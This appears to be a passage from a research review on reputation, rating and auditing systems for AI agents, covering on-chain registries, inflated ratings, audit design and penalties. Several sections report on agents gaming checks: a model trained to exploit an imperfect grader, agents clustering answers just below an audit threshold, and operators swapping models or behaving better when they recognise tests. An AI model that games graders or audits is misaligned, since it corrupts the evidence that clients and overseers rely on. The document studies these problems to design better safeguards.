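| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged raters are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The jobs may have happened despite the missing evidence, since a client may use a free service or not attach a receipt. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked at the payment histories of raters on Base. Only 6.2% of these raters had sent any payment of the type that agents there commonly use, and they supplied 5.1% of the feedback.

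The researchers flagged raters whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. This can happen innocently, for example when an employer funds accounts for several staff or strangers withdraw money from the same exchange. The researchers ignored funding from programs on the blockchain, but that would not remove every innocent case. But in the largest groups, raters also rated many agents one after another and reused the same scores and tags, which suggests automation rather than independent clients.

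Flagged raters did not always inflate scores. Among agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged raters, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

A few addresses have supplied a large share of the feedback from the start. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that one address had supplied 645 of the 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents. By early December 2026, ASPERN, a commercial data provider, had counted 912,753 agent ratings, 34% of them from ten addresses. Ratings have become somewhat less concentrated since October, when that share was 42%, according to ASPERN's *Overview*. But over the same period, the share of rated agents with exactly one rater rose from 81% to 92%, so clients cannot check whether raters agree about those agents.

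### Different quantities in one average

The number in a feedback record can measure almost anything. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests tags for star ratings, the percentage of time a service is available, response time in milliseconds, revenue in dollars and the yield of a trading agent. Whether a high number is good depends on the tag, since high revenue is good but a high response time is bad.

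Even under the same tag, raters can use different scales. Xiong and colleagues found that half of the values under "review" on Ethereum lay between 4 and 86, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. If one client gives 4 out of 5 and another gives 86 out of 100, both are fairly pleased, but their average score is 45. On Base, all 2,946 values under "trade" were 0 and all 957 under "miner-vouch" were 1, so neither tag could be used to distinguish between agents.

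Because the registry accepts a wide range of numbers, one rating can overwhelm the rest. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. Limiting values to 100 would prevent this, but on each blockchain the median agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to raise its average above 90. Submitting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum.

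The registry's own averaging function requires clients to list the raters whose feedback they want to include. This excludes unknown accounts, but clients must already know which raters to trust.

Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each tag a fixed unit and range, limiting each rater's influence, and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. These changes would make ratings easier to compare and harder to fake. But a median can hide real differences. If clients record approval as 100 and disapproval as 0, a provider with 55% approval and one with 95% approval both have a median of 100.

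Few of the common tags concern correctness. On Ethereum they include trust, quality and whether the agent can be reached, though a reachable agent can still misread contracts. On BNB Smart Chain they include personality and knowledge, and on Base many concern the risk of dealing with a particular party.

If a score measured a lasting quality of an agent, the agent should score similarly on different blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation across blockchains in the scores of agents registered on more than one. This evidence is only indirect because they had to rely on owners' unverified statements about which registrations belong to the same agent.

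The records also contain little information about summaries, advice and research. Among agents with a usable description, 67% advertised trading or related financial services. Data, research and analysis accounted for 7% on Base and less than 3% on each of the other two networks.

### What payment and validation can prove

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring every rating to refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. This would make false ratings more expensive and exclude those from people who never dealt with the provider. A provider could still create false ratings by paying itself from a second account, losing only the transaction fee.

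Even a genuine payment only helps show that the job took place. Clients generally pay before they receive the work or soon after, when a confident error still looks like a good result. If the polished provider from the earlier example attached a valid receipt to each of 100 ratings, 36 of its 90 approvals would still be for wrong summaries.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal, records more than a payment. The client first locks up the money, the provider submits its work, and only a designated evaluator can mark the job as complete. A completed job shows that the evaluator accepted the work, which is useful if the evaluator can find errors. An evaluator who reads only the summary has the same difficulty finding them as a client would.

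The Validation Registry comes closest to storing outcome labels. The provider asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The draft that set out this procedure suggests several kinds of validator:

- **People or firms that run the job again**, with a deposit that they can lose for a false report.
- **Programs that check a cryptographic proof** that a particular model produced the output.
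- **Secure hardware** that certifies which software ran.
- **Trusted judges.**

The first three mainly test whether the provider ran the computation it promised. In a discussion thread about *ERC-8004*, the developers of a service called AgentChain describe a dispute procedure in which the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the computation, until they reach a single step that a program can check. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The procedure can catch a provider that secretly used a cheaper model, but not a model that misreads the indemnity clause, because the promised computation itself produces the misreading.

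A trusted validator could compare the summary with the contract and produce a real outcome label. But only the agent's owner or operator can request validation, and they name the validator in the request. A provider that is right 60% of the time could build a perfect validation record by submitting only its easiest work or choosing a lenient validator.

| Record | Did the job happen? | Was the client content? | Was the output correct? |
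|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | Not shown | Only if the rater was a real client | Not shown |
| Proof of payment | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Evaluator's acceptance | Work was submitted | The evaluator was | Depends on how well the evaluator can check |
| Proof of computation | The computation ran | Not shown | Only if running the promised program guarantees a right answer |
| Outcome label | An output existed | Not shown | Yes, unless the label is mistaken |

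The Validation Registry was not live on any of the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data. According to the spring 2026 documentation for Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, an adapted copy of the registry software, this part of the standard was "still under active update" and would be revised later in the year. Quicknode's list of contract addresses included a third contract on test networks in April, but the official list's entry for 0G Labs' network, announced in July, included only the identity and reputation contracts (0G Labs, 2026).

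Activity in the registry would not necessarily mean that anyone was checking answers. For example, the registry could work with a score proposed in Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, which rates an agent's security risks from 0 to 100.

### Cairn and the evidence lost by avoiding bad agents

Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a shared service that agents can consult before they use a tool, a data source or another agent, and where they can leave a rating afterwards. Ratings run from 0 to 1. Cairn combines them with a version of the Beta formula in which each rating loses half its weight every three days. If n is the total weight that remains and m is the resulting Beta score, the published score is

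c × m + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3).

The number c expresses confidence, and a low value pulls the score towards 0.5. An agent that received ten perfect ratings today has m = 11/12 and c = 10/13, so its score is 0.82. After six days with no new ratings, the total weight has fallen to 2.5 and the score to 0.63, so an agent must keep earning good ratings to keep a good score.

Cairn's scores came within 0.017 of true accuracy in a simulation where honest raters were told the outcome of every job. If raters had instead approved 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, the score of an agent that was right 60% of the time would have settled near 0.82, an error of 0.22, or about 13 times as large.

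Chard and colleagues also added agents that rated others dishonestly. Cairn still worked while these agents were a minority, but as their share approached half, it began marking almost every honest agent as bad. On Base, flagged raters supplied 92.6% of the scored feedback, so if most of those flags are right, Cairn's method could not correct the scores there.

Another simulation tested how clients' choice of agents affects the evidence. Some agents always gave wrong answers, and an F1 score from 0 to 1 measured how well the reputation scores identified them. F1 was 1.00 when clients picked agents at random and 0.94 when they picked agents in proportion to their reputation scores. It fell to 0.07 when clients hired only agents with a reputation score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

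The strict rule failed because clients stopped hiring an agent once its score dropped, so no new ratings arrived to confirm the judgement. The simulations calculated confidence as n / (n + 5), where n is the total weight of the agent's ratings. Four fresh bad ratings give a confidence of 4/9, or 0.44. After six days without work, those four ratings together weigh as much as one fresh rating, and confidence falls to 1/6, or 0.17. Cairn then has almost as little information about this agent as about one that nobody has tried.

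The rule was meant to steer clients away from bad agents, so a low F1 does not mean that clients hired more of them. But under the rule, newcomers, bad agents and good agents with an unlucky start look much alike. Clients could keep the evidence current by giving a small share of jobs to low-rated agents, though some of that work would be bad. If nobody can check the work, those jobs would produce more satisfaction ratings but no better evidence of correctness.

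Warnings can also be hard to find in a large collection. Chard and colleagues tested whether Cairn could use a description of a task to find the tool or data source that an agent had used for it. When most of the ratings for that tool or source were bad, it appeared among the first five results only 34% of the time, compared with 72% otherwise. Reports of failure resemble the task description less closely than reports of success do. A client searching for a suitable tool may therefore miss reports that others tried an obvious candidate and found it poor.

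### Two scores for the same agents on Moltbook

Chard and colleagues also applied Cairn's rating method to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. They took the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each. Moltbook already tracked each agent's reputation as karma, which reflects how other users respond to the agent.

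Karma and the judge's ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. Median karma was 117 for agents the judge rated low and 116 for agents it rated high. Three comments give only a rough picture of an agent, which weakens the correlation, but this would rarely reduce a strong relationship to almost nothing.

Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity and carries almost no information about the trustworthiness that the judge observed. However, the study had no outcome labels, so it cannot show that the judge's scores tracked correctness better than karma did. The judge assessed qualities such as good faith, relevance and soundness of reasoning. It most often faulted low-rated agents for low effort and self-promotion, which a reader can notice without knowing whether a comment is true.

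A second judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the same comments, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with the first judge's. This is good evidence that the two applied the instructions similarly, but their scores would also correlate if both rewarded careful-sounding prose and neither could tell which claims were false. The judges agreed least on comments with middling scores, where a client would most need help.

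### Different agents behind one name

Hu and colleagues argue that even a perfect record of correctness may not predict what an AI agent will do next, because everything behind the agent's name can change while the name stays the same. An agent consists of a language model, written instructions, tools, stored memory and the software that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these overnight. The company that supplies the model may also update it without telling the operator.

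Suppose an agent has completed 500 jobs and outcome labels show that 460 were correct. Its Beta score is 461/502, or 0.92. The operator then switches to a cheaper model that is right 60% of the time. After 50 more jobs, 30 of them correct, the score is still 491/552, or 0.89, because 500 of the 550 labels, though accurate, are for the old model's work.

Hu and colleagues call the deliberate version "config-swap laundering" and name ERC-8004 among the systems that allow it, because the standard ties an identity to a blockchain account rather than to the software behind it. Owners can also sell an established identity by transferring its token. The transfer clears the agent's payment address but not its ratings, so the buyer acquires those too. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents. Many may have been harmless, because some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them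 to their users.

Hu and colleagues also doubt that bad ratings can discipline an agent. Using a model does not change its weights, operators can erase its memory, and a new identity costs almost nothing. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and that clients should rely on technical limits and live monitoring instead. These controls could stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account, but they would not help much with the contract summary, because a monitor would have to check the contract to notice that the agent had confused two companies.

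One reply is that reputation can discipline operators even if it cannot discipline software. A firm that earns money from an agent has reason to protect its ratings, much as a restaurant does after changing its chef. Hu and colleagues accept this where the operator is identifiable, but they expect such cases to become less common as agents delegate to other agents and some run without a responsible owner. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to open networks where anyone can register under a new account.

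Another reply, which Hu and colleagues themselves support, is to reset an agent's ratings whenever the agent changes. The registry would detect changes by linking each identity to a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, instructions, tools and memory. But it is hard to decide which changes should count. An agent that remembers its conversations would lose its ratings after each one if memory counted, while tracking only the model would let an operator rewrite the instructions and keep the old ratings.

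Frequent resets are especially harmful when ratings are uninformative. In the earlier example, distinguishing a provider that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time took about 80 outcome labels or 1,300 satisfaction ratings per provider. If both providers complete 200 jobs a week and change their instructions every week, a registry can tell them apart before each reset using outcome labels, but not using satisfaction ratings. If the registry could tell which changes are small, it could keep part of the old evidence after those changes.

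Clients also need to know when an agent has changed. Chain.Love advises raters to put the model and version in the optional feedback file, but a client may know only what the operator has told it. The TRACE standard could give clients better information. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed it to produce verifiable evidence about AI agents while they run (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). If that evidence covers the model and instructions, a client could confirm that the agent is the same one earlier clients rated. The accuracy of the earlier ratings would still depend on how well those clients had judged the agent.

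Gradual expiry, as in Cairn, works even if nobody announces a change, but it requires a steady supply of ratings. With a half-life of three days and a constant flow of ratings, the score is about as precise as one that counts the last 8.7 days of ratings at full weight. To tell the 80% and 60% providers apart, a registry would need about 9 outcome labels or about 150 satisfaction ratings per provider per day. On Base, the average rated agent had received 4.3 ratings in just over three months.

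## How much checking makes a reputation informative?

Even nine outcome labels a day are expensive if each takes an expert an hour, so a registry that wants labels for summaries or advice can afford to audit only a sample of the work. The sample size it needs depends on whether it aims to measure how often the provider is right or to make careless work unprofitable.

### Measuring a correctness rate

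If auditors check n outputs chosen at random and judge them all correctly, the share they find correct estimates p with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.7, about 81 audits are enough to estimate p to within 0.10, and about 323 are enough to estimate it to within 0.05. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many audits.

The provider's volume of work affects the number of audits needed only when that volume is small. If an agent completes 10,000 jobs before its operator changes the model, 81 audits cover less than 1% of them. If it completes only 50, auditors must check 32 of them, nearly two thirds, to reach the same precision.

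A registry can put audit results directly into the Beta formula, as *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) does. If the auditors are right, the resulting score estimates how often the provider is right, which a score built from satisfaction ratings does not.

Random audits often miss rare catastrophic errors. If one output in 100 contains such an error, an audit of 81 randomly chosen outputs has a 44% chance of finding none.

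### Correcting ratings with audits

A registry has many ratings but few audits, so it might use the audits to learn how to interpret the ratings. It could do this with the formula from the approval model, p = (s − b)/(a − b). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

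In the earlier example, s = 0.86, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, which gives p = 0.80. If b is really 0.75, p is only 0.73. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method also assumes raters do better than chance, so a must be larger than b.

Estimating b takes many audits because only wrong outputs provide information about it. If the provider in this example is right 80% of the time, four audits in five provide no information about b. Even with unlimited ratings, estimating p to within 0.10 through the formula would take about 1,100 audits of this provider, compared with 62 if we ignored the ratings and counted the correct outputs.

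The formula can therefore save work only if a registry measures a and b on some providers and applies them to others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, judged them. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones depended on both the model and the subject:

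| Subject | a − b for Gemma's answers | a − b for Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's uncorrected approvals put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same a and b put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that wrongly ruled out any lead for it. With separate values for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. A registry therefore needs to estimate a and b for each provider and each type of task, which uses up most of the saving.

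Fiedler recommends a method called PPI++, which starts from the audits and uses the ratings only to adjust them. The estimate is

share correct in the audited sample + λ × (approval share in all work − approval share in the audited sample).

If clients rated the audited sample lower than the provider's work overall, the sample was probably a little worse than usual, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ shrinks towards zero when ratings carry little information. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 14.9-point lead was too large.

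PPI++ also shows how far ratings can reduce the number of audits needed. If 70% of outputs are correct (p = 0.7) and clients approve 90% of correct outputs (a = 0.9) and 70% of wrong ones (b = 0.7), an unlimited supply of ratings reduces the audits needed for a margin of 0.10 from 81 to 76. If clients approved only 30% of wrong outputs, the number would fall to 51.

### Making careless work unprofitable

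Audits can also discourage a provider from cutting corners. Suppose a provider gains 2 by cutting corners on a task, loses 50 if caught, and is caught 80% of the time when that task is audited. If auditors check a share q of tasks, the provider's expected loss each time it cuts corners is q × 0.8 × 50 = 40q, which exceeds the gain when q is above 5%. The 50 could be a fine, or the future income the provider loses when its score falls.

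The calculation assumes that cutting corners always causes an error and that careful work never does. Carelessness usually just makes errors more likely. If careful work is right 95% of the time and careless work 60%, cutting corners adds 35 points to the chance of an error, so the audit rate must be at least

2 / (0.8 × 50 × 0.35) ≈ 14%.

At that rate, a careful provider loses about 0.29 per task in penalties for its honest mistakes.

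Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, apply the same reasoning to a market in which owners of idle graphics cards run AI models for strangers. The market holds each payment for a week, and a worker caught cheating loses all the payments still held. Busier workers have more to lose, so they don't need more audits. With a 90% detection rate and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 audits per worker per day are enough, whether the worker completes 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

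Deterrence can therefore require much less auditing than measurement. At 0.32 audits a day, collecting the 81 labels needed for a rough estimate of p would take more than eight months.

Auditors' mistakes limit what penalties can do. If audits often condemn honest work, a rate high enough to deter cheats also drives honest workers away. Lin and Zhang prove that, in their model, a workable rate exists only if

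f/d ≤ ε/γ.

Here f is the chance that an audit judges honest work to be cheating, d is the chance that it catches cheating, ε is the share of income that an honest worker will accept losing to false accusations, and γ is the share of the payment that cheating saves. If cheating saves the whole payment (γ = 1), audits catch 90% of cheating (d = 0.9), and honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income (ε = 0.01), then f can be at most 0.9%. Auditing more often or holding payments for longer does not raise this limit. Two lawyers could easily disagree about more than 1% of contract summaries, so a market for such work would need an appeals process before accepting payments.

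In theory, a larger penalty can replace frequent audits. Raising the cost of being caught from 50 to 500 would reduce the required audit rate from 5% to 0.5%, and in the model of *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), too, the best audit rates fall as penalties rise. An experiment on training gives a reason for caution. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small language model to earn high scores from an imperfect automatic grader. Random audits replaced some scores with those of better graders and fined answers that the first grader had overrated. The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine while keeping their product the same, then measured how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training:

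| Audit rate | Size of fine | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training, because a few enormous fines make the model's updates erratic. A human operator who can read the rules and calculate the expected loss might respond differently, but operators who train their agents on the penalties they receive could have the same problem.

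Reputation can also reinforce audits. *AME* (2026), a design for crediting contributors in AI markets, includes a simulation of 100 agents in which auditors check 10% of the work. Adding a reputation score raised honesty by about as much as increasing the audit rate to 14% would have.

### Random and unannounced audits

A registry with few auditors might send them only the work that clients complained about, which can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the plain provider was right 80% of the time and the polished one 60%. Out of every 100 summaries from each provider, clients rejected 22 of the plain provider's, of which 8 were correct, and 10 of the polished provider's, of which 6 were correct. Auditors who checked only the rejected summaries would find the plain provider right 36% of the time and the polished one 60%. They would also miss 36 of the polished provider's 40 errors,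 because clients had approved those summaries.

Auditors can still check suspicious work more often if they also sample the rest and weight the results. For example, if they check every rejected summary and a random tenth of the approved ones, each approved summary they check should count ten times.

Audits must also be unpredictable. A provider that knows which jobs auditors will check can use an expensive model for those and a cheap one for the rest. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for managing long-running personal agents, treats predictable audits as no better than none when an agent games the system.

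Lin and Zhang's market chooses which jobs to audit after the work is finished. Once the record of a job is in a public log, a new public random number appears. A program combines the record and the random number into a number between 0 and 1, and auditors check the job if the result is below the published audit rate. The worker cannot know in advance which jobs will be audited. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the market's operator cannot secretly exempt favored workers.

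An agent can learn a fixed rule for choosing suspicious work. In one version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues audited answers whenever two graders disagreed by more than a set amount. They found slightly more answers than expected just below that threshold, though the difference from random audits was not statistically significant. Per audit, threshold-based and random auditing improved the model about equally.

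### Where outcome labels can come from

Each way of producing outcome labels leaves some errors out:

| Source | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Works on the real job | Errors the expert cannot recognise |
| Test tasks with known answers | Cheap to mark | Failures on work unlike the tests |
| Splitting work into checkable parts | Lets programs do much of the checking | Omissions, and errors in how the parts fit together |
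| Later real-world outcomes | Can expose errors that every reviewer missed | Errors that cause no visible loss, or surface too late |
| Reproducible third-party evaluation | Many clients share one test | Bias in the choice of tests |

Mittal suggests that clients send an unfamiliar agent a task whose answer they already know before trusting it with the real contract. An agent that is wrong 14% of the time would still pass 20 such tasks in a row about once in 20 attempts. To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the client needs 59 passes in a row.

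Operators may also recognise the tests. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on ordinary work, but its operator notices half of the tests and switches to a better model that is right 95% of the time. The agent's measured accuracy will be 77.5%. Random audits of finished work avoid this problem, but someone must then produce the right answer for each audited job.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that a client should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the client keeps dividing the task until each piece can be checked by an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof. For example, instead of a contract summary, a client could request a list of obligations, each with the party that owes it and the exact words of the clause. A program can confirm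 that the quoted words appear in the contract, and a person can compare each entry with its quotation in seconds.

This would probably expose the swapped companies in Mittal's example, but it would not reveal a clause the agent left out or an amendment elsewhere that cancels one of the obligations. Some work can hardly be divided. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks which are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, require either highly trusted providers or expensive oversight. For these tasks, the proposal relies on the trust that a reputation system is supposed to supply.

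Mittal proposes that an independent evaluator test an agent once and issue a signed result that many clients can use. For example, the evaluator could certify that version 3.2 of an agent summarises indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time on a named test, but does worse on texts above 8,000 tokens. The result would apply only to that version and would expire after thirty days. The evaluator publishes a transcript that others can reproduce, so clients rely less on its judgment. It can also post a bond that it loses if a repeat of the test shows that it inflated the result.

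Repeating a test can catch invented results, but not a biased choice of questions. Operators can also train on public tests, while private ones are harder for outsiders to reproduce. Mittal's final safeguard is for clients to compare an evaluator's predictions with the results they observe. This works when clients eventually learn whether the answer was right, but it fails for tasks such as a legal summary that nobody rereads.

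Audits that take less work often don't establish whether an answer is correct. *Clarus* (2026), a system for coordinating AI research agents, uses three such audits. A program confirms that an output exists and cites its evidence, a language model judges the output's quality, and a third check compares several agents' outputs for the same task. These checks can catch empty or careless work, but a well-cited false conclusion could pass all three if the agents share the mistake.

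### Proof that a program ran

Lin and Zhang's audits check whether a worker ran the agreed model, not whether its answers are right. In the simplest version, the auditor runs that model on the same input and compares the two outputs token by token. Like the computation checks proposed for ERC-8004's Validation Registry, this exposes a worker that used a smaller model, but it doesn't reveal when the agreed model misreads the input.

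The cryptographic proofs that Tomašev and colleagues discuss can keep data private, but they have the same limit unless the program is a reliable check, such as one that adds a column of payments.

Proof of which version of an agent wrote an answer is still useful when combined with audits. Suppose 323 audits show that one version summarises supply contracts correctly 70% of the time. If a client can confirm that the same version wrote a new summary of a similar contract, they can estimate a 70% chance that the summary is correct, but they still don't know whether it is.

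Mittal argues that trust protocols in general have a similar limit. They can record evidence, price reliability and direct work towards better providers, but they cannot ensure that a particular answer is right, because only the people and applications at either end can determine that.

### Recording the strength of each check

A record that mixes expert reviews with automatic scans can mislead even if every entry is accurate. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose storing seven facts about each result: the agent, the task, the verification method, the outcome, the strength of the verification, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. Strength is a rank. For software, an automatic code scan ranks below running tests, which ranks below review by an expert trying to break the program.

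The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus 10 security tasks that only automatic scanners checked. A second agent has completed 50 debugging tasks, but experts reviewed 30 of its security audits and found 85% successful. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher, but the cards rank the second higher because the debugging record doesn't count and the expert reviews outweigh the scans.

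Chishti and colleagues present a concept, not a working system, and they leave open how to measure strength. A weighted score needs more than a rank, because a rank does not show how many scans equal one expert review. The approval model suggests a way to estimate such ratios. The hypothetical consistency check described earlier needed about 1,500 results per provider to do what about 80 outcome labels could, so one label is worth about 19 such checks for that purpose. But measuring the pass rates requires outcome labels, and the rates can differ between providers, as Fiedler found with AI judges.

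*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that decides which claim to keep when agents that share a memory contradict each other. An agent's trust score changes only after someone or something outside the system has settled whether its claim was correct. The system ignores how confident the agent says it is.

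Every agent starts with a score of 0.5 in each subject, and a good record in coding has no effect on its score in medicine. Without new results, the score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead of the plain success rate. The security agent with an 85% success rate over 30 reviews would score 0.68, compared with about 0.81 if it had the same rate over 300 reviews.

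To choose between conflicting claims, the software combines trust in each agent with the strength and age of the evidence, and it keeps both claims if their totals are too close. In a synthetic test, it decided 57.7% of conflicts and was right in 69.2% of those. With every agent's trust fixed at 0.5, it decided 32.6% and was right in 63.2% of those, so a record of settled outcomes added useful information. In a test on real rumours from social media, the full system's gain over keeping the latest claim was not statistically significant.

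If nobody determines whether an agent's claims are correct, its score stays at 0.5. This score does not help a client choose, but it avoids presenting popularity as accuracy.

### From checkable tasks to unchecked ones

If a registry keeps a separate record for each type of work, many of those records will be nearly empty. The registry could fill the gaps with evidence from related tasks. It might even use an agent's record on tasks that programs can check to predict how well the agent will summarize and advise.

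Xia and Wang tested part of this idea on 14 agents that used seven kinds of app. Choosing the best agent for each app, instead of the best overall, raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784. In a simulation with very different agents and one result per skill, borrowing evidence between related skills reduced routing regret from 0.176 to 0.107. Routing regret is the average gap in true competence between the agents a system chooses and the best ones available. Borrowing made little difference when there were many results per skill.

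Borrowing also meant that a misleading record in one skill could make an incompetent agent look like the best choice for another. In one test, this raised routing regret from 0 to 0.94. The borrowing looked justified because the two skills were strongly related. Requiring some direct evidence of the second skill stopped the basic form of the problem, but not every form.

Xia and Wang exclude summarising, writing and translation. Using an agent's record on checkable tasks to predict its performance on these requires knowing how closely the two are correlated. Suppose agents' scores vary equally on checkable tasks and summaries, and one agent scores 20 points above average on checkable tasks. If the correlation is 0.8, the best linear prediction is that it will score 16 points above average on summaries. If the correlation is 0.2, the prediction is 4 points above average.

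Measuring that correlation requires outcome labels for both kinds of work. Experts could audit 81 summaries from each of 30 providers, or 2,430 in all, and a registry could then apply the result to hundreds of other providers. This might be a good use of a limited budget, but the correlation may not last. Once operators know that checkable tasks determine their scores for everything else, they have reason to improve only on those tasks.

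### When auditors miss the errors too

If auditors pass wrong summaries as often as correct ones, audits fail for the same reason as ratings with a = b, and more audits do not help. A stronger auditor could reveal the problem, but there may not be one yet for some forecasts, research conclusions and strategic advice.

Penalties also stop working when audits are too inaccurate. If an audit catches only 1% of errors, the expected penalty for cutting corners is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 even when every task is checked, which is less than the gain of 2. The penalty would have to be at least 200 to remove the incentive. If auditors are equally likely to condemn good work and bad, no penalty is large enough, because careful and careless providers lose the same amount on average.

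A bond is money that a provider deposits and forfeits if found at fault. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the client accepts the work by default but can challenge it within a fixed period by depositing a matching sum. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their deposit. If the winner takes the loser's deposit, a client can expect to gain from a challenge only if it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of winning. A client that knows only that the polished provider is wrong 40% of the time would therefore never challenge a summary. Even if it did, a panel that missed the same errors as the client would side with the provider.

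Bonds can still enforce promises that are easier to check than correctness. A provider could lose its deposit for using a cheaper model than it promised, quoting a clause that does not exist, or hiding a failed search. This would remove some causes of error, though not honest misreadings.

Proof that an answer was right or wrong may also come later. For example, a court may eventually rule on who must pay for a warehouse fire, which will show whether the summary was right. By then, a deposit returned after a week can no longer be used to penalize the provider. If only 2% of errors come to light while the deposit is still in place, it must be at least 100 to offset a gain of 2. Tomašev and colleagues would also lower a provider's reputation for errors discovered after the dispute period, but this affects only providers still in business under the same name.

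Liability worked well in the credence-goods experiments because the software recorded which treatments had failed. A guarantee that pays for a loss whatever its cause could avoid the need to prove fault. Suppose one contract in 200 leads to a loss of 10,000, and the client is insured against it only if the summary was right. A provider that promises to cover any uninsured loss should expect to pay an average of 50 for each wrong summary. This comes to 20 per job for a provider that is right 60% of the time and 10 for one that is right 80% of the time. The better provider can therefore charge less for the guarantee, so clients can learn something from the price even if nobody audits a summary.

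Providers need some idea of their own error rates, or at least a long enough record of claims, to price a guarantee. They must also be able to pay claims, and clients with a guarantee may take less care to insure themselves. Above all, the error has to cause a loss that someone can see. A false conclusion in a research review may waste years of other people's work without anyone making a claim.
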